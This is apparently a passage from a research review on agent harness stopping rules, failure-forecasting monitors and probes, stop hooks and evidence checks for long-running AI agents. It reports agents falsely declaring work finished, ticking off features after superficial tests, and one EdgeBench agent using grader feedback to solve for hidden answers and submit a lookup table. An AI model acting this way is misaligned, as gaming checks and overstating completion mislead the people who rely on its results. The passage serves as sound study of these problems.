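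The theory left open a middle band in which a stall might change the best decision. Zheng and colleagues estimate from other models' runs that, for a rule that looks one step ahead, knowing the length of the stall changes the decision at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE. At the other steps, headroom alone gives the same decision.

### Three harness rules, replayed

The first rule starts a fresh run with the remaining time whenever the agent quits, and keeps the best result. The second also does this when a run stalls. The third ends a run when its headroom suggests little further improvement.

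To apply the headroom rule, the harness repeats the same steps after every 2.5% of the budget:

1. It computes the run's headroom.
2. It looks up how much other models' runs gained over the next tenth of the budget when they had similar headroom and had used a similar share of their time.
3. It compares that gain with a price for the time. If the gain is too small, it ends the run.

If the threshold for continuing is 15 points per full budget, the next tenth of the budget must be expected to add 1.5 points. The run continues if similar runs gained 3 points over that tenth, and ends if they gained only 1. When the agent quits by itself, the harness starts a new run, as it does under the first rule.

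| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a quit | One run with the same time allotted | +4.4 (3.0 to 5.8) | +3.5 (2.2 to 5.5) |
| Restart after a quit | Two shorter runs that use the same working time | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.7) | +9.6 (6.2 to 13.3) |
| Restart after a quit or a stall | Restart after a quit only | −4.6 (−8.5 to −1.3) | −11.5 (−15.7 to −7.9) |
| Stop on headroom | Best simpler rule at the same working time | +5.9 (2.6 to 9.2) | +5.4 (1.5 to 10.1) |

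The rows use different comparisons, so the +5.9 for headroom and the +4.4 for restarts can't be compared directly. Restarting after a quit used more computation than a single run, by 26% of a budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE, because it filled time that the agent had left unused. The headroom rule was compared with simpler rules, including restarting after a quit, that used the same amount of working time, on average half of a budget.

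Restarts help only if the harness keeps the best version from any attempt. When Zheng and colleagues scored the final state of the last attempt instead, restarting was 7.7 points worse than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points worse on FrontierSWE.

The stall rule in the table restarts a run after 20% of the budget without improvement. Other thresholds between 5% and 30% did no better than simpler rules at the same working time. Replacing a working run with a fresh one after 10% of the budget lowered the score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE, compared with letting it continue. Even after 30% of the budget without improvement, continuing a run beat starting a fresh one by 6.2 points on AutoLab (2.6 to 10.9).

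Where FrontierSWE had five complete runs, replaying the stall rule with all five instead of three barely reduced its loss, from 10.5 points to 10.0. The number of runs might have mattered because each restart in the replay needs another recorded run, and a rule that restarts often soon runs out. A shortage of runs could then make the rule look worse than it is.

The third rule uses elapsed time and other models' histories as well as headroom. To test how much headroom contributes, Zheng and colleagues replaced it with the length of the stall and kept everything else the same. The gain fell from 5.9 points to 2.6 on AutoLab and from 5.4 to 1.2 on FrontierSWE. Using the length of the stall alongside headroom added less than a point. When they chose the settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the headroom rule still gained 6.3 and 5.5 points.

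The two successful rules help different models. Restarting after a quit added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 on AutoLab and 7.3 for Gemini, both of which stop early. The headroom rule added almost nothing for those two but added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often works until the deadline. The headroom rule's advantage shrinks to 2.1 points on AutoLab and 1.3 on FrontierSWE as average working time approaches a full budget, because little time is left to save.

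### The reference score, and what to do on a new task

The rule uses the 75th percentile of other models' scores as its reference. Changing the percentile matters little on AutoLab, where the gain is 5.2 points with the median and 5.7 with the 90th percentile. On FrontierSWE, the gain with the median is only 3.3 points. Stopping as soon as a run reaches the reference gains 2.4 points on AutoLab and nothing on FrontierSWE, so the rule's advantage depends on weighing the remaining gap against the time.

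If a company has no other runs to compare with, it could use the verifier's maximum score as the reference and use data from other tasks to estimate the likely gains. In the replays, this method gained 2.4 points on AutoLab (0.6 to 4.1) but only 0.6 on FrontierSWE (−1.0 to 1.2), where most runs finish far below the maximum and so always appear to have plenty of room to improve. For a new task, Zheng and colleagues recommend restarting the agent when it quits, keeping the best version, and not treating a stall as a reason to end the run.

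Even this advice requires a grader that can score unfinished work. In the log script example, the hidden tests run only once, at the end, so a harness could not have determined which of two attempts was better. It would have to run the verifier during the run, and withhold the results from the agent if the tests are supposed to stay hidden.

### Why agents quit on AutoLab and time out on terminal tasks

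Agents ended about two-thirds of the AutoLab runs themselves, whereas the time limit ended 79% of the unsolved runs in Li and colleagues' 90-minute benchmark. Very little of this gap is explained by the fact that the AutoLab figure includes every run and the other only failures. The 79% figure seems to cover 15 models, which together solved only 30 tasks. Even if the agents ended all 30 of those runs themselves, the time limit would still have ended 75% of all runs, solved and unsolved.

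The choice of models doesn't explain it either, because GPT-5.5 was tested in both. It used an average of 73 of the 90 minutes on the terminal tasks, but typically only 21% of its AutoLab budget, or about 25 minutes on a two-hour task.

A more likely reason is the kind of work. AutoLab gives the agent a program that already runs, and after each improvement the agent has something it could reasonably hand in. No failing test shows that the result isn't good enough. Most of the terminal tasks start with something broken or missing, and they are designed to be hard to finish in time. An agent on such a task often has an obvious reason to continue and too little time to finish. AutoLab's time limits are longer, and its designers chose them to allow several rounds of experiments.

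The harness matters too. In the three-hour benchmark of Li and colleagues, an agent can't end an unsolved run just by claiming to be done. Xu and colleagues tried several harnesses on 25 AutoLab tasks, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another. The prompt in the higher-scoring harness told the agent not to submit its first working version, but the harnesses also differed in other ways. In the main AutoLab study, which used the same harness as the terminal benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 still tended to quit early, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out of time. So the harness alone can't explain the difference between the benchmarks.

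### Long runs against fresh attempts

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), which Zheng and colleagues mention, seems to contradict the finding that a working run is worth more than a fresh one. It found that the gains from extending a long session eventually fall below those from independent attempts.

That study uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. If all attempts are independent and equally good on average, the best of *j* attempts beats the best of *k* others with probability *j*/(*j* + *k*). The best of twice as many attempts therefore wins two times out of three, a gain of about 120 Elo points, whether the number goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. A session that gains less than this when its computation doubles is doing worse than repeated attempts would.

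The two findings are compatible if starting afresh becomes better than continuing only late in a run. The replays show that fresh runs do worse when they replace a run at 10% of its budget, or after a long stall within the recorded time, but not that continuing would remain the better choice for days. On AutoLab, two half-length runs beat one full-length run by 2.5 points, but many agents quit in the first half, so a second run mostly fills time that would have gone unused. On FrontierSWE, where agents typically worked for longer, two half-length runs lost by 7.3 points.

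*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment that kept agents from quitting early on 13 open-ended tasks, with runs that lasted from several hours to several days. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness sent it a message that the task had no fixed end and that it should continue. The researchers set the budgets at about the point where single runs stop improving. With equal computation, the best of four shorter runs had a higher average score than one long run on nine tasks, a lower one on three, and the same score on one. This supports the idea that fresh attempts eventually become a better use of computation than continuing a single run.

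Cai and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the accumulated work. It starts four agents in separate sandboxes and continues with the best one. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, four new agents each get a copy of the leading agent's files but not its conversation. Each works for about 6% of the budget, and the best one takes over. The method had the highest average score on 12 of the 13 tasks.

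| Method, with equal computation | Average score over 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 |
| Four new agents from the best files, twice | 0.78 |

These averages are scaled so that the worst result on each task is near 0 and the best is near 1, which can make small differences look large. On one task, the three methods' unscaled averages ranged only from 72.6 to 72.8. On another, the new method raised the average score of a single run from 24.6 to 49.5.

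The result fits the replays better than it first appears to. Restarts in the replays probably lose because they discard the agent's files, whereas the new agents here start from the best version so far. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 tasks. Single runs averaged 0.45, clearing the conversation without adding agents gave 0.55, adding agents that kept the conversation gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.71. Clearing the conversation alone was unreliable, since it raised the average on six tasks and lowered it on five.

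In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues took AutoLab runs at about their midpoint and continued each from the same program in two ways. One agent kept everything it had learned, while the other started with an empty conversation, no notes and no comments in the code. For six of the seven models, the next version of the program scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, when the agent kept its experience. An agent that forgets its failed experiments may repeat them. But the researchers also saw some agents hold on to a wrong conclusion or keep refining a poor approach.

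That comparison covers only the next saved version, while Cai and colleagues give four agents time to develop their ideas and then choose the best, so only one of the new agents needs to do well. In one run on a task that involved packing shapes into a rectangle, three of the four new agents stayed close to the existing approach and the fourth switched to a very different one. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

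Cai and colleagues first planned to bring in new agents when a run stalled. In 15 of 25 early tests, the budget ran out before any were brought in. Small improvements kept resetting the stall timer, even when a run was only refining a weak approach, so the researchers switched to bringing in new agents on a fixed schedule. This is another reason not to rely on the time since the last improvement, because a run can be far below what is possible without ever appearing to stall.

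Headroom predicts the average gain across many runs, but not whether a particular agent will abandon its current approach. In the experiment, eight single runs on one task finished with scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps remained after much more work. The weaker runs had plenty of headroom and didn't use it.

### What a recording can't answer

A replay is exact only for rules that end a run early. Replaying a rule that restarts the agent also requires assuming that the agent would behave the same way with less time. That seems reasonable for agents that rarely check a clock, but it could be wrong if the harness shows the agent how much time remains. The replays also leave out the resources needed to run the verifier and set up a new sandbox.

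The largest gap concerns the runs that the agents ended themselves. Neither benchmark made a stopped agent continue, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer what it might have gained from sibling runs that never stopped. If told to continue, an agent that has declared its work finished may find a real improvement, or it may recheck the same files until the time runs out. The replays therefore can't show whether a harness should restart an agent that quits or send it back to work.

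The paper's closest evidence comes from EdgeBench, a benchmark whose harness doesn't let agents stop. Of the progress models made between hours 2 and 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6. But EdgeBench publishes only average curves, which don't separate agents that had tried to stop from those that would have kept working anyway.

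## Forecasting tests: can agents or monitors tell how a run will end?

A harness that can grade unfinished work can use headroom to decide whether a run should continue. Most harnesses have no grade until the run ends, so they would need a forecast. The agent could make one, since it can read the whole history. A separate monitor could also make one from the agent's text or the model's internal calculations. Researchers have tested both, mostly by making a forecast from a point partway through a recorded run and comparing it with what happened later.

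### Progress reports

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents can report how far along they are. They used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani studied. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partway through, or finished. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and inspected its state. They accepted either of the first two labels if the agent had not yet changed anything.

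Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four usually left out the label. Among the others, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

(The figures for Sol and Astra overlook a formatting fault that made the strict version of the test reject many of their labels.)

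The agents underestimated their progress more often than they overestimated it. In the five models that did worst partway through, 82–90% of the wrong labels at that point were for a stage the agent had already left, and 10–18% were for completion, given too early. Astra's wrong labels on finished tasks were also for earlier stages. The wording of the labels may explain some of this. Errors were most common in tasks with several faults, where an agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix the next might well call itself "ready to act".

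It is unclear whether better reports would lead to better decisions. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-run labels were wrong. In a live test with eight models, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with a harness that relied on progress labels than with one that stopped when the agent made no tool call. With the label-based harness, 22.7% of runs ended because of missing labels and only 1.6% because of premature claims of completion. The two harnesses also gave the agents different instructions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

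### Running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs without a limit. In other runs, they told the agent to work for a set length of time.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical forecast error | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in keeping to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
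| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 4% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 63% | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 39% | 1.8 times |

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, but these agents forecast more time than they used. A run without a limit lasts until the agent decides to stop, so an agent that forecasts 15 minutes and stops after 6 may have overestimated the work or stopped before finishing it correctly.

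Fable forecast best but was the worst at working for the requested time, so better forecasts did not go with better control. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Astra did not always use the time well. In 74 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified, the agent ended by rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it slept after it appeared to have finished. For each agent, the longest request led to a higher score than the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

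### Budgets and doomed runs

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast the budget a run still needs. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, solved box-pushing puzzles, searched for information, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without a budget limit, then showed the model the history up to each turn. At each point, the model had to give a range for the budget still needed or say the task could not be finished within the budget.

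In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. In failed runs, with 60% of the budget gone, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

This optimism is compatible with the high time forecasts in AgentTime. A model could underestimate the tokens it needs and still overestimate the minutes if it generates tokens faster than its forecasts imply. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

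Lin and colleagues calculated that if a harness ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would save 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are surprisingly large given how late the models predict failure, probably partly because a single "impossible" ends the run, and a model that predicts success on most turns may still give that answer early.

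Better forecasts seem to allow better decisions here. Gemini was the best at recognising failure in three of the four task types. Its forecasts saved 56% of the tokens in failed runs, with false alarms on 2.8% of the checks in successful runs. Opus's forecasts saved 28%, with false alarms on 2.2%. However, the simulated harness made these decisions, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether agents would act on their own forecasts.

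Agents also overestimate their chances when asked for a probability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Estimates were most realistic when the agent was asked to look for bugs. An agent's optimism about a run may therefore depend partly on how the harness prompts it for an estimate.

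### Probes that abort failing runs

A monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own opinion. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They tested three small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on an item-crafting game and a simulated online shop. The method works as follows:

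1. Record 800 runs for each model and environment, and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. For each of the first six rounds, train a probe to predict eventual failure from the model's internal state at the end of its action.
3. Use separate runs to set a threshold for each round. The harness aborts a run if its risk score exceeds the threshold.
4. Search 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saves the most computation while keeping enough of the successful runs.

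Recall here means the share of would-be successful runs that pass every check. The researchers control it over the whole run because each check can reject more of these runs. If two checks each pass 98% of them, together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones.

By default, the method requires recall to be at least 2 points above the target on the runs used to search for settings. This safety margin is not a formal guarantee. To get one, the developer must fix the thresholds and then test them on new successful runs. If the result is good enough, the developer can have 95% confidence that true recall meets the target. This takes at least 59 successful runs for a target of 95%, and 299 for 99%, even if the monitor aborts none of them. The guarantee applies only to runs of the same kind and doesn't cover how much computation the monitor saves.

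With a 95% target, the probes saved between 14% and 45% of all generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. For one model in the crafting game, a monitor that used only observable behaviour saved 25%, while the probe saved 42%. The probe could predict failure fairly well after the first round, but such an early signal may reflect the difficulty of the task more than anything that has gone wrong.

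These runs had at most 20 rounds, and early forecasts may be much harder on longer work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested measures of a model's uncertainty on long research tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. The measures predicted failure only weakly until 80–90% of the run was over. An agent's earlier uncertainty can become irrelevant when it changes its approach. The study did not test internal probes, but their early success in short games is little evidence that they would work on a three-hour run.

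### Saving energy on a laptop

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to save power when agents run on a personal computer. It uses information the model already produces: the lowest token probabilities in each step, the length of the output, and the overlap between one step and the next. The monitor is a set of small decision trees trained on finished runs, with a separate monitor for each model, type of task and step. The harness consults it once, at a chosen step.

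For a model with 30 billion parameters, the monitor reduced wasted energy by 15–20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successful runs. On software repair, the saving was 18–19% when the check came after step 5. Pham and colleagues don't guarantee a level of recall. They show results at different thresholds, and the user has to choose one. They count the energy spent on an aborted success as waste, so a monitor that aborts runs too readily can increase waste. For a much smaller model, the monitor did no better than guessing.

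### Predicting the reward during training

Early forecasts can also reduce the computation needed for training. In reinforcement learning, a model often attempts the same task several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. Normally, each attempt has to finish before a verifier can score it. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead stopped coding runs at 40 turns and had a language model predict how good they were.

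That model scored each unfinished run against a weighted list of criteria for its task, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or tested its edit. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the lists by comparing earlier attempts with their final test results. After training with these scores, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 51.6% of new tasks. It solved 49.7% after ordinary training on full runs, and 44.5% before either kind of training.

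The method used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used for the earlier attempts or for writing the lists. The reported error estimates do not cover chance differences between training runs, so a repeat might not reproduce the 1.9-point lead.

The forecasts were weak. When two attempts had different final results, the early scores ranked them correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training can tolerate this because errors partly cancel over many comparisons, but a run stopped because of a wrong forecast is lost. The early scores also let the model learn from more tasks. Ordinary training discarded 34% of the groups of attempts because every attempt in the group had the same final result, while the new method discarded only 10%.

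But a full run averaged about 60 turns. If training stops at turn 40, the model gets no direct reward for ending a longer run well.

### When aborting pays

| Method | Saving | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the agent's first "impossible" (Lin and colleagues) | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | Success rate falls 1.6–4.2 points |
| Probes with a 90% recall target (Ruan and colleagues) | 25–60% of all generated tokens | About 10% of successes |
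| Probes with a 95% recall target | 14–45% of all generated tokens | About 5% of successes |
| AgentStop (Pham and colleagues) | 15–20% of wasted energy | Under 5% of successes |
| Early reward in training (Yao and colleagues) | 53% of training tokens | None directly; the trained model solved 1.9 points more |

The savings are shares of different totals, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Whether a method is worthwhile also depends on the value of a successful run.

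Suppose that 30 of 100 runs would succeed, and that a monitor aborts 60% of the failures and 5% of the successes. On average, it stops 42 failures and 1.5 successes. If each aborted run had $1 of computation left, the monitor saves $43.50, so it pays for itself if a success is worth less than $43.50/1.5, or $29. The net result per 100 runs is a gain of $13.50 if a success is worth $20, and a loss of $106.50 if it is worth $100.

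The same monitor is much less useful for an agent that usually succeeds:

| Runs in 100 that would succeed | Failures stopped | Successes lost | Monitor pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 0.5 | $109 |
| 30 | 42 | 1.5 | $29 |
| 90 | 6 | 4.5 | $2.33 |

Late alarms save less. If only 20 cents of computation remained in each aborted run, the $29 limit would fall to $5.80.

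The saved money could also pay for more attempts. If a full run costs $2, $43.50 buys nearly 22. On new tasks with the same 30% success rate, these runs would produce about 6.5 successes, well above the 1.5 lost. If the harness instead used them to retry the aborted tasks, about 7% of the retries would have to succeed to make up the loss. Whether that many would succeed depends on why the original runs were failing.

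### Knowing that a run will fail is not knowing what to do

In the log script example, the agent stuck on its installation command might succeed in a fresh attempt. If the logs were missing from the sandbox, every attempt would fail. A monitor could correctly predict failure in both cases, but a retry could help only in the first.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish three reasons for failure. The task may be too hard for most models, in which case the harness should stop or ask a person. The model may be too weak, and a stronger one might succeed. Or the model may be capable of the task but have had a bad run, in which case the harness should retry.

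Researchers trained monitors on 3,492 software-repair runs by seven models to predict which runs would fail. Such monitors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. The monitors reached about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

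Knowing that a task is hard can still save money, because the harness can abandon it, but difficulty is a poor guide to which failed runs to retry. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten failures are then on hard tasks, where a retry works 10% of the time. A monitor that detects only difficulty would retry those and miss the failures on easy tasks, where a retry would work 90% of the time.

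Something similar may have happened with FailFast–RestartSmart, an earlier system that restarts runs it expects to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the system used 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs. But Shi and Assunção report that its restarts raised the success rate by only 0.2 points.

Correcting an agent during a run can make it fail more often, even when the monitor is good at predicting failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rate of another model, GLM-4.7, fell by at most about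 4 percentage points.

As with repairs, if a monitor's interruptions turn a share *r* of failures into successes and a share *d* of successes into failures, they help only when the failure rate is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small benefit. In the full test, the largest significant gain was 2.8 points. An accurate monitor may raise *r* and lower *d*, but both also depend on how well the agent copes with an interruption.

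### Why a monitor may fail on another model

Probes are tied to a particular model because each model represents information differently. Monitors that use text or probabilities are easier to transfer, but models also differ in writing style, confidence and types of failure. In AgentStop, low token probabilities helped identify failures by the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) transferred failure predictors between four models on tau2-bench, and their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 but stayed above chance.

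A monitor can also rank another model's runs correctly and still abort too many or too few of them. Suppose it aborts any run with a risk score above 0.8, which includes 5% of the first model's successful runs. If a second model writes less confidently and this raises all its scores by 0.1, the ranking of its runs stays the same, but the monitor might abort 20% of its successful runs.

Average results can hide poor predictions for individual agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a predictor on agents absent from its training data and found that the errors in its probabilities were concentrated in particular agents. A developer who changes models would therefore need new labelled runs to check the monitor. Ruan and colleagues recommend updating the probes and thresholds when the runs change. A new guarantee of 99%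 recall would again require at least 299 successful runs.

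## Trials of stopping rules: refusing, checking or limiting the agent's decision

A harness doesn't need a forecast to change when a run ends. It can refuse to let the agent stop, ask for evidence that the work is done, hand the decision to another agent, or announce a limit. These rules don't change the model, and developers already use all of them. But controlled trials are rare. Most reports describe what happened with a rule in place and have no matching runs without it.

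### Refusing to let the agent stop

A stop hook is a harness rule that intercepts the agent's attempt to end its run. For the agent that declared the log script finished too soon, it would work like this:

1. The agent writes that the script handles all the logs, and makes no tool call. Without a hook, the run would end here.
2. The harness runs the hook, a small program that can read the clock, run a test or refuse every time.
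3. If the hook refuses, the harness adds a message to the history, such as "You have 40 minutes left. Keep working."
4. The model receives the history again, including its own announcement of success, and has to do something else.
5. The cycle repeats until the hook accepts a stop or the budget runs out.

The message in step 3 does not include anything about compressed logs, so the agent might rerun only the visible test. The three-hour terminal benchmark by Li and colleagues gives the agent more information, because its harness rejects a stop only after the work has failed the verifier's check.

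*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at ByteDance, uses a stop hook in every run and also resumes runs that crash. It has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software projects, machine-checked proofs and games, with 12 hours for each. The average scores, out of 100, kept rising until the end:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Share of the gain after hour 2 that came after hour 6 |
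|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26% |

These shares are somewhat lower than the 31–43% that Zheng and colleagues give for the same benchmark. Progress had slowed by either set of figures. At a steady pace the share would have been 60%, because the last six hours make up 60% of the time between hours 2 and 12.

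The slowdown is very regular on average. The researchers fit each model's average score after *t* hours with the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the level at which the score would flatten out, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time needed to reach half of that level, and *β* (not the repair risk of the earlier formulas) sets how steeply the score climbs. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the later averages with a typical error below one point. That could help someone choose a time limit for a whole set of tasks. It is little help with a single run, because the curves for single tasks have long flat stretches and sudden jumps.

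The table can't show what the hook achieved. Every run had one, and some of the agents would have kept working without it.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved improving the software used to train and run AI models, with 12 or 24 hours for each task. The paper picks out three runs in which the agent declared its work complete and the hook sent it back. The scores in these runs then rose by 7%, 14% and 25%. The largest gain came from a GLM model, whose score went from 365 to 456 on a task about speeding up a calculation. Because the runs were selected as examples, they show that an agent can declare its work complete too early, but they give little evidence of how often a refusal improves the result.

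Late gains were more modest across the full set of 150 runs. The best score improved during the second half of the budget in 135 of them, but the median gain was only about 3% among runs that already had a score at halfway. Gains exceeded 10% in 33 runs. Long stalls were again a poor reason to give up, since 51 runs set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one.

The replays did not show whether a harness should send a stopped agent back to work or start a new one. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, against 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs. The result favours sending the agent back, although the separate runs ended at a fixed time rather than when the agent chose to stop.

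### What a refusal can cost

Both benchmarks are about as favourable as possible to refusing an agent's decision to stop, because nearly every stop is early. EdgeBench's designers looked for tasks on which no current agent could get the top score, and Infrathon's scores have no upper limit, whereas most ordinary jobs can be finished.

The earlier formula for repairs gives a rough idea of the cost when the work may already be done. Suppose that further work after a refusal fixes a faulty result 20% of the time and ruins a sound one 5% of the time:

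| Chance that the work is already sound | Effect of refusing every stop | Effect of refusing only when an exact test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 points | +10 points |
| 80% | 0 | +4 points |
| 90% | −2.5 points | +2 points |

An indiscriminate hook therefore suits an agent whose claims are often wrong, but becomes harmful as the agent improves. EdgeBench and Infrathon would not reveal this harm because both keep an agent's best score, even if the agent later spoils its work after a refusal.

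Even when nothing breaks, the extra computation may buy nothing. A stop hook would add to the fruitless rechecking that Yang and colleagues observed.

If the task is impossible, refusing to let the agent stop makes it waste the rest of its budget and prevents it from honestly reporting that the task can't be done. The vending-machine agent that kept exchanging messages long after its "final response" shows what this can look like.

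Long runs with repeated grading also give agents more opportunity to exploit the grader. While building EdgeBench, the researchers found an agent that had made more than 400 submissions on a fluid-dynamics task. It used the reported errors to set up equations, solved them for the hidden answers, and submitted a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.0. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks affected by such exploits. There is no evidence that the stop hook caused them, but an agent that has run out of legitimate approaches and isn't allowed to stop has time to look for exploits.

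### Letting the agent stop only with evidence

A harness can instead make the agent support its claim. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a method called Evidence-Carrying Termination, which uses three records. The first is a contract, fixed before the run, that lists the answers the task requires and the calculations the agent may use. The second is the harness's ledger of tool results, with the source and scope of each. The third is a certificate that the agent submits when it tries to stop. For every answer, the certificate gives a value, the ledger entries behind it and the calculation that connects them.

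An ordinary program then checks the certificate. Suppose the agent must report the total number of errors on Monday and Tuesday, and its tools return 120 and 95. The agent may stop if it reports 215, cites both results and names addition as the calculation. The program repeats the addition and sends the agent back, with a reason, if the reported total is 251, if the agent never looked up Tuesday, or if the second number comes from Wednesday. A confident tone doesn't affect this check, whereas it seemed to sway the language models that judged Advani's customer-service records.

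Liu generated 36 test tasks and made eight faulty versions of each, 288 in all, in which the agent should not yet stop. In one version an answer was missing, and in another the agent cited a result that did not exist. Evidence-Carrying Termination accepted none of the 288. The critic from an existing agent system accepted 252, the same number as a rule that accepts the agent's own claim to be finished. A language model that read the whole record accepted 56, but it also refused to end half of the 36 runs without faults.

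The score of zero is limited evidence for the method, because a rule that never accepts a stop would also score zero. Liu also designed the faults to break the requirements that the program checks, and acknowledges that this favours the method.

A second experiment is more informative, because the agents could respond to a refusal. They started each of 22 new tasks three times from an incomplete state, and could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. Of these 66 runs, 40 ended in an unsupported answer with the critic and its controller, compared with none under Evidence-Carrying Termination. Evidence-Carrying Termination also accepted all 66 runs that began with the work complete.

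However, after being sent back, the agents recovered in only 18 of the 66 incomplete runs, and 17 of those went on to finish. Some others evidently needed only to correct the certificate, since the published totals imply that 31 of the 66 runs ended in supported answers, compared with 26 under the controller. The remaining 35 ended without an accepted answer. So the rule turned most of the 40 false completions into unfinished runs, and only about five into correct ones. That still helps a user who would have acted on the false answer. The rule used about 4,650 extra tokens per run, which cost a quarter of a cent.

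The program checks the certificate only against the record, so it can miss errors in the record itself. If a tool returned the wrong number, the program would repeat the sum and accept it. The contract can also be incomplete. If the contract for the log script omitted compressed files, an agent could satisfy it without opening one. The method suits questions with a computable answer better than open-ended software work. A program can't verify "the script handles every file" by recalculating a value, although a contract could require a passing test on a compressed log.

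A rejected certificate also doesn't show that the task is impossible. Liu leaves the decision about giving up to a separate rule, and all the tasks were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a real task that can't be done.

### Separating the worker from the judge

When work has no contract that a program can check, another agent usually judges it instead. Anthropic describes its experience with this in two posts about agents that build software over many hours.

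The earlier post, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, appeared in November 2025 and deals with projects too long for one context window, which a series of agents work on in turn. A later agent would sometimes see how much its predecessors had built and declare the whole project finished. Anthropic's remedy was a checklist kept outside the conversation. According to ericfode's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the first agent writes a file that often lists more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marks them all as failing. The next agent can see what is missing as well as what exists. But agents still ticked off features after superficial tests, such as checking the code without trying the buttons on the screen.

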